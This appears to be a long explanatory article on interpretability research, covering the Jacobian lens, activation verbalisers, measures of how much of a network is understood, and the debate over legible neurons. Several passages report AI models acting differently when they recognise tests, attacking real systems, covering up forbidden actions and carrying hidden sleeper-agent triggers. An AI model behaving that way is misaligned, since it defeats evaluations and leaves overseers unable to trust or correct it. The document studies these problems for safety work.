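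In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words in the lens were "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the rest of "crookedly" in the last few layers. The output contained no sign of the calculation. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool, lets people try the same thing on the open model Qwen, with questions such as how many legs there are on the animal that spins webs.

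**Checking the lens.** The researchers tested these readings by swapping one concept for another. They asked the model to think of a sport, saw "Soccer" in the lens, and exchanged it for "Rugby". If V is a matrix with the two lens vectors as its columns, the swap is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Its rows are probe vectors that each read one of the two concepts without interference from the other, like the exact probes for cats and happiness. The function σ swaps the two readings, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The model then answered "Rugby".

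This is not very surprising, because the method chooses vectors by their effect on the model's words. In a better test, the researchers found a vector for each concept by averaging activations, then split it into a part made of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only about 6% to 7% of the variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and swapped each for another concept's. Swapping the lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of what a model stores about a concept therefore seems to have little direct effect on whether the model can name it.

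The lens only has vectors for single tokens, although the researchers describe extensions to phrases, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A one-word reading can also mislead, since "seven" in the lens doesn't show how the model did the subtraction. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* makes this point by separating methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group.

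It may also depend on the model. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the older logit lens did better than the new lens on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are tiny compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's findings, but it is evidence against the new lens being better on every model.

**Trained verbalisers.** *Activation verbalisers* are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in full sentences. They can therefore express ideas that a ranking of single words can't, such as "the user is probably a nurse". LatentQA, one method that Barez and colleagues cover, trains a verbaliser on activations paired with questions and answers about the prompts that produced them. Researchers can then insert a new activation into the verbaliser and ask, for instance, what it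 encodes about the user.

A verbaliser has a stronger form of the weakness found in overly complex probes. It is a capable language model, so it may recover the gist of the prompt from the activation and work out a plausible answer by itself. If a prompt mentions a hospital shift, "nurse" could be the verbaliser's inference rather than the model's. Fluent answers to questions about ordinary prompts are therefore poor evidence of what the model inferred.

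A stricter check uses a fact that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret that researchers have trained into one copy of a model but not another. When both copies process the same text, the verbaliser should produce the secret from the first copy's activations but not from the second's. As with a probe, only an intervention can show whether the secret affects what the model does.

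## Measuring how much has been interpreted and what remains opaque

Researchers have no agreed way to combine the results of probes, interventions and traced circuits to estimate what fraction of a network they understand. Published figures range from below 0.01% to above 90%, largely because they are percentages of different things.

### Four measures of coverage

The most common measure applies to sparse autoencoders and other methods that rebuild an activation h as an estimate ĥ. *Variance explained* is

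1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. When Anthropic's researchers trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

This measure weights information by how much it changes the activation, which may have little relation to how much the network's output depends on it. Suppose the variance in a layer's activations comes from three independent sources, with 80% from the topic of the text, 19% from its grammar, and 1% from the presence of a negation. An autoencoder that captures topic and grammar perfectly but drops negation explains 99% of the variance, but if later layers have no other source for the negation, they will treat "not guilty" like "guilty".

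*Loss recovered* takes the network's needs into account. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers run the model with ĥ in place of h and calculate

(L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss when they set the whole activation to zero. Zeroing a layer of the residual stream wrecks a model, so L_zero is very high and even a mediocre reconstruction gets a good score.

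Suppose that the loss of the model in the example is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the rebuilt activation and 10 with zeros. The autoencoder then recovers 7.8/8 = 97.5% of the loss. To judge how bad an increase of 0.2 is, we can work out how much less training would have done the same damage. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted curves for how loss falls with training. For models of the best size for their training budget, the curve is roughly

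L = 1.7 + k/C^0.15

where C is the amount of computation used in training, k is a constant, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training removes. The rebuilt activation raises the removable part from 0.3 to 0.5, which corresponds to training with (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15) ≈ 30 times less compute.

| Model | Loss | Loss recovered | Compute that would give the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
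| One layer rebuilt | 2.2 | 97.5% | 3.3% |
| Two layers rebuilt, if the second adds another 0.2 | 2.4 | 95% | 0.35% |

An autoencoder can therefore explain 99% of the variance and recover 97.5% of the loss while undoing most of what the model's training achieved. These numbers are invented, but *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) describes a similar gap in real models. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. OpenAI estimated that its autoencoder with 16 million latents reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Studying circuits made of latents requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which can make the model's predictions even worse.

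Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, agreed with Bushnaq that loss recovered gives misleadingly big numbers and that effective compute is a better measure. Neel Nanda replied that the right curve for a given model is usually hard to find, so he reports the plain change in loss.

For a circuit, the usual measure is the share of a behaviour that remains when researchers disable the rest of the network. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. This circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the right name. An average can hide errors that cancel out. If the model's log-odds for the right name are 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's are 7 and 1, the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that these scores are also very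 sensitive to details of the method, such as what replaces the disabled parts. The 87% also covers only one kind of sentence, so it doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 small as a whole has been interpreted.

A blunt measure of progress is how often researchers find their own explanations satisfying. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and how easily they were satisfied. Even in the successful cases, they explained only part of what the model did on each prompt.

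### What these explanations leave out

The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to rebuild has some structure. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark called it *dark matter* in a 2025 paper and found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same texts as smaller ones. The half that no linear map could predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned concepts than the other half, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. Making autoencoders bigger may therefore never remove this half, which still accounted for a proportional share of the damage that the error did to the model's predictions.

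In an attribution graph, this missing part appears as error terms. Suppose a unit receives an input of 5, with 2 coming from other units and 3 from an error term. The graph accounts for the total exactly, but nobody knows what most of that input represents or where it came from.

Attribution graphs don't show how attention patterns form, which researchers have explained only for induction heads and a few other cases. In a preliminary result from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), interactions between pairs of features lowered a head's attention scores on multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects. A full account would have to cover such pairs throughout the model. If a query and a key each contain 50 active features, one head has 2,500 possible interactions for one pair of tokens.

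**Behaviour spread over many tokens.** Each attribution graph explains the choice of one token. An AI agent might form a plan early and carry it out over thousands of tokens, and separate graphs for those tokens wouldn't necessarily reveal it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe one attempt to work at a larger scale, using autoencoders on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Averaging suits properties that last, such as a polite tone, but it loses the order of events. A turn in which a model considers cheating and then decides against it could have nearly the same average as one in which it decides to cheat.

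Lisa Schut and colleagues gave good evidence in 2023 that neural networks can learn concepts that humans have no name for. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for concepts missing from human games, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters afterwards did better on new positions of the same kind, so people can learn some of these concepts from examples before anyone has a word for them. A method that asks a language model for a short description will have trouble with such concepts, and may produce a fluent description that is wrong. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, raises this danger about activation verbalisers.

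Showing that a model contains a deception feature is much easier than showing that it contains no others. A proof of absence also has to cover the unexplained part of the activations. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 1% of the variance equals the contribution of about 41 average directions, and a rarely active concept contributes less than most. If deception occurs in none of 10,000 random texts, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence, and more testing lowers that limit only slowly. The sample might also never include the particular trigger that activates a sleeper agent. Nanda doesn't see a realistic way to understand models well enough for "robust guarantees", according to remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*.

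### The dispute over legible neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons looked hopeless to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 points out of 14. An OpenAI project that year counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues for the claim in its title.

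Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*, begins by withdrawing some of its evidence. *Zoom In* described a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output appeared to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. The team took this to be superposition, with the network storing "car" where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure. He also offers a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to both cars and cats, suggesting that it detects a V shape common to both.

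He blames most of the other tangled neurons in InceptionV1 on its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He then found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, a neuron covered a broader concept, such as cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition had been the cause, the smaller versions should have combined unrelated concepts instead.

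For language models, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them *poles*. He estimates that in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Some of a neuron's jobs look unrelated until one follows it through training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and then began responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization*. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

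The essay drew both excitement and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three objections:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.
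- Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

Potts had defended the field in 2025, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, against criticisms including the claim that neural networks cannot be interpreted in any meaningful sense. Cammarata has said that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

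The figures of 90% and 0.01% are compatible because they describe different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles for which someone can name a main function. Hilton's 0.01% is about how the whole model works, and it has to be a judgement because nobody has a list of everything there is to understand. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons. Labels for the neurons are useful, but they don't explain on their own which pairs interact, on which inputs or to what effect.

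### Testing the claim about neurons

Earlier work supports part of Cammarata's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. The paper, from the research laboratory Transluce, uses gradients to find the neurons that matter for a given behaviour. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model used a singular or plural verb. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

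This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can be a useful part of a small circuit for verbs and still do something unrelated on other texts. But Arora and colleagues tested their neurons by intervention, on tasks with checkable answers, and they needed no extra network that might introduce its own errors.

In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

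They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A language model that read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. After the researchers switched a neuron off, replacing its strong activations with ones predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

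The second test is the most demanding, because a description must match how strongly the neuron responds at each token and correctly state its effect on the model. The comparison with random text is much easier, because a description that says "Colorado" will distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responds to all the mountain states. Descriptions can also easily miss a neuron's rare roles. For example, one neuron that Tigges and colleagues examined responds to Colorado and, occasionally, to tornadoes. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

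A 2.9% rise in loss may also matter more than it sounds. On the curve used earlier, an increase from 2.0 to 2.058 is equivalent to cutting training compute to about a third.

The sparsity figures came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token was still about twenty times as high.

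| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone reading an explanation, the number of neurons matters more than the share. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, nobody could follow what they all contribute to one token without a way to summarise them.

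inneratom-ai also found that the Goodfire figure leaves out one part of the model. Every token passes through a *shared expert* as well as the ones the router picks, and the Goodfire team left it untouched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brought the number needed down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. None of this tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which depends on labels rather than on sparsity.

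The choice of texts affects all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters recalls that researchers wanted to understand models partly to foresee harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A test on ordinary text contains few such situations, so neurons that make no difference to average loss could still be essential in the cases people worry about.

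This weakens the evidence for superposition from polysemantic neurons, which was never strong, but it does not refute superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects some superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so the need for superposition is greater there, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If this is right, researchers could read concepts off individual neurons inside MLP blocks but would still need probes, which are subject to interference, to read the stream.

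### The turn to pragmatic research

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse engineering before this dispute began. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues said they would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with *proxy tasks*. A proxy task has an objective result, and success at it should make researchers more confident of reaching the real goal.

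One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They judged new designs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. Perfect accuracy would have been a clear success, but nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error was. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the disappointing comparison with ordinary probes, and think they would have progressed faster if they had used such tests from the start.

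Another reason was that partial understanding had already proved useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the tests had stopped working, even though the team had no circuit for how the model recognises a test. The 8% is uncertain because the steering only partly removed the awareness and may have had other effects.

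*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't call ambitious research useless, and it accepts that the new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, saying that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Since 3 December 2026, its stated priority has been research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with descriptions of what models think at different levels of abstraction.

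Lindsey's reasons have more to do with what models now do than with failures of the old programme. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who reads only a model's text may therefore miss more of its thinking, which makes reading activations more urgent. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking and what in the context prompted its behaviour. A well-tested probe might partly answer these questions even if most of the network remained unexplained.

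### The case for full understanding

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected use. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have found little to do if they had considered only plans that might produce useful results within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which can reduce risk considerably without a deep theory of intelligence.

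*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that practical tests will push out research aimed at understanding. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and on a practical task they are compared with methods that only use a model's text. Researchers then continue with whichever methods win, which may not be the ones that taught them the most. This risk is real, but without practical tests, researchers spent a long time improving scores that partly random autoencoders could nearly match.

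Leo Gao of OpenAI is the best-known defender of the ambitious goal. He thinks that understanding why a model fails lets researchers fix the cause, while an intervention found without that understanding may stop working on the next model. He also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, provided they change the networks they study.

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones the same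 search found in ordinary networks with a similar loss.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. One MLP neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so it finds the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the last token, and the model predicts the matching mark.

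This account includes what determines where the head attends, which an attribution graph leaves out. The circuit is also sufficient for the task, since it works with everything else held fixed. Removing its few connections breaks it.

Another circuit determines how many brackets the model closes at the end of a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. Researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model omit a closing bracket, and when they tested it, the model made that mistake. Few explanations of ordinary language models have passed a test of this kind.

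Gao's sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, and their circuits cover much simpler behaviour than the lies and hidden plans that the pragmatic teams want to catch. Gao doubts that training such networks will ever be as efficient as the best methods, but he expects to narrow the gap. He argues that even an interpretable model 100 times behind the frontier, roughly one generation of GPT, would be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. Such a theory would help with today's models only if they work in a similar way to sparse ones. To test this, his team has begun to train sparse networks alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. Researchers can then make a change in the sparse network and see whether it has the same effect in the dense one.
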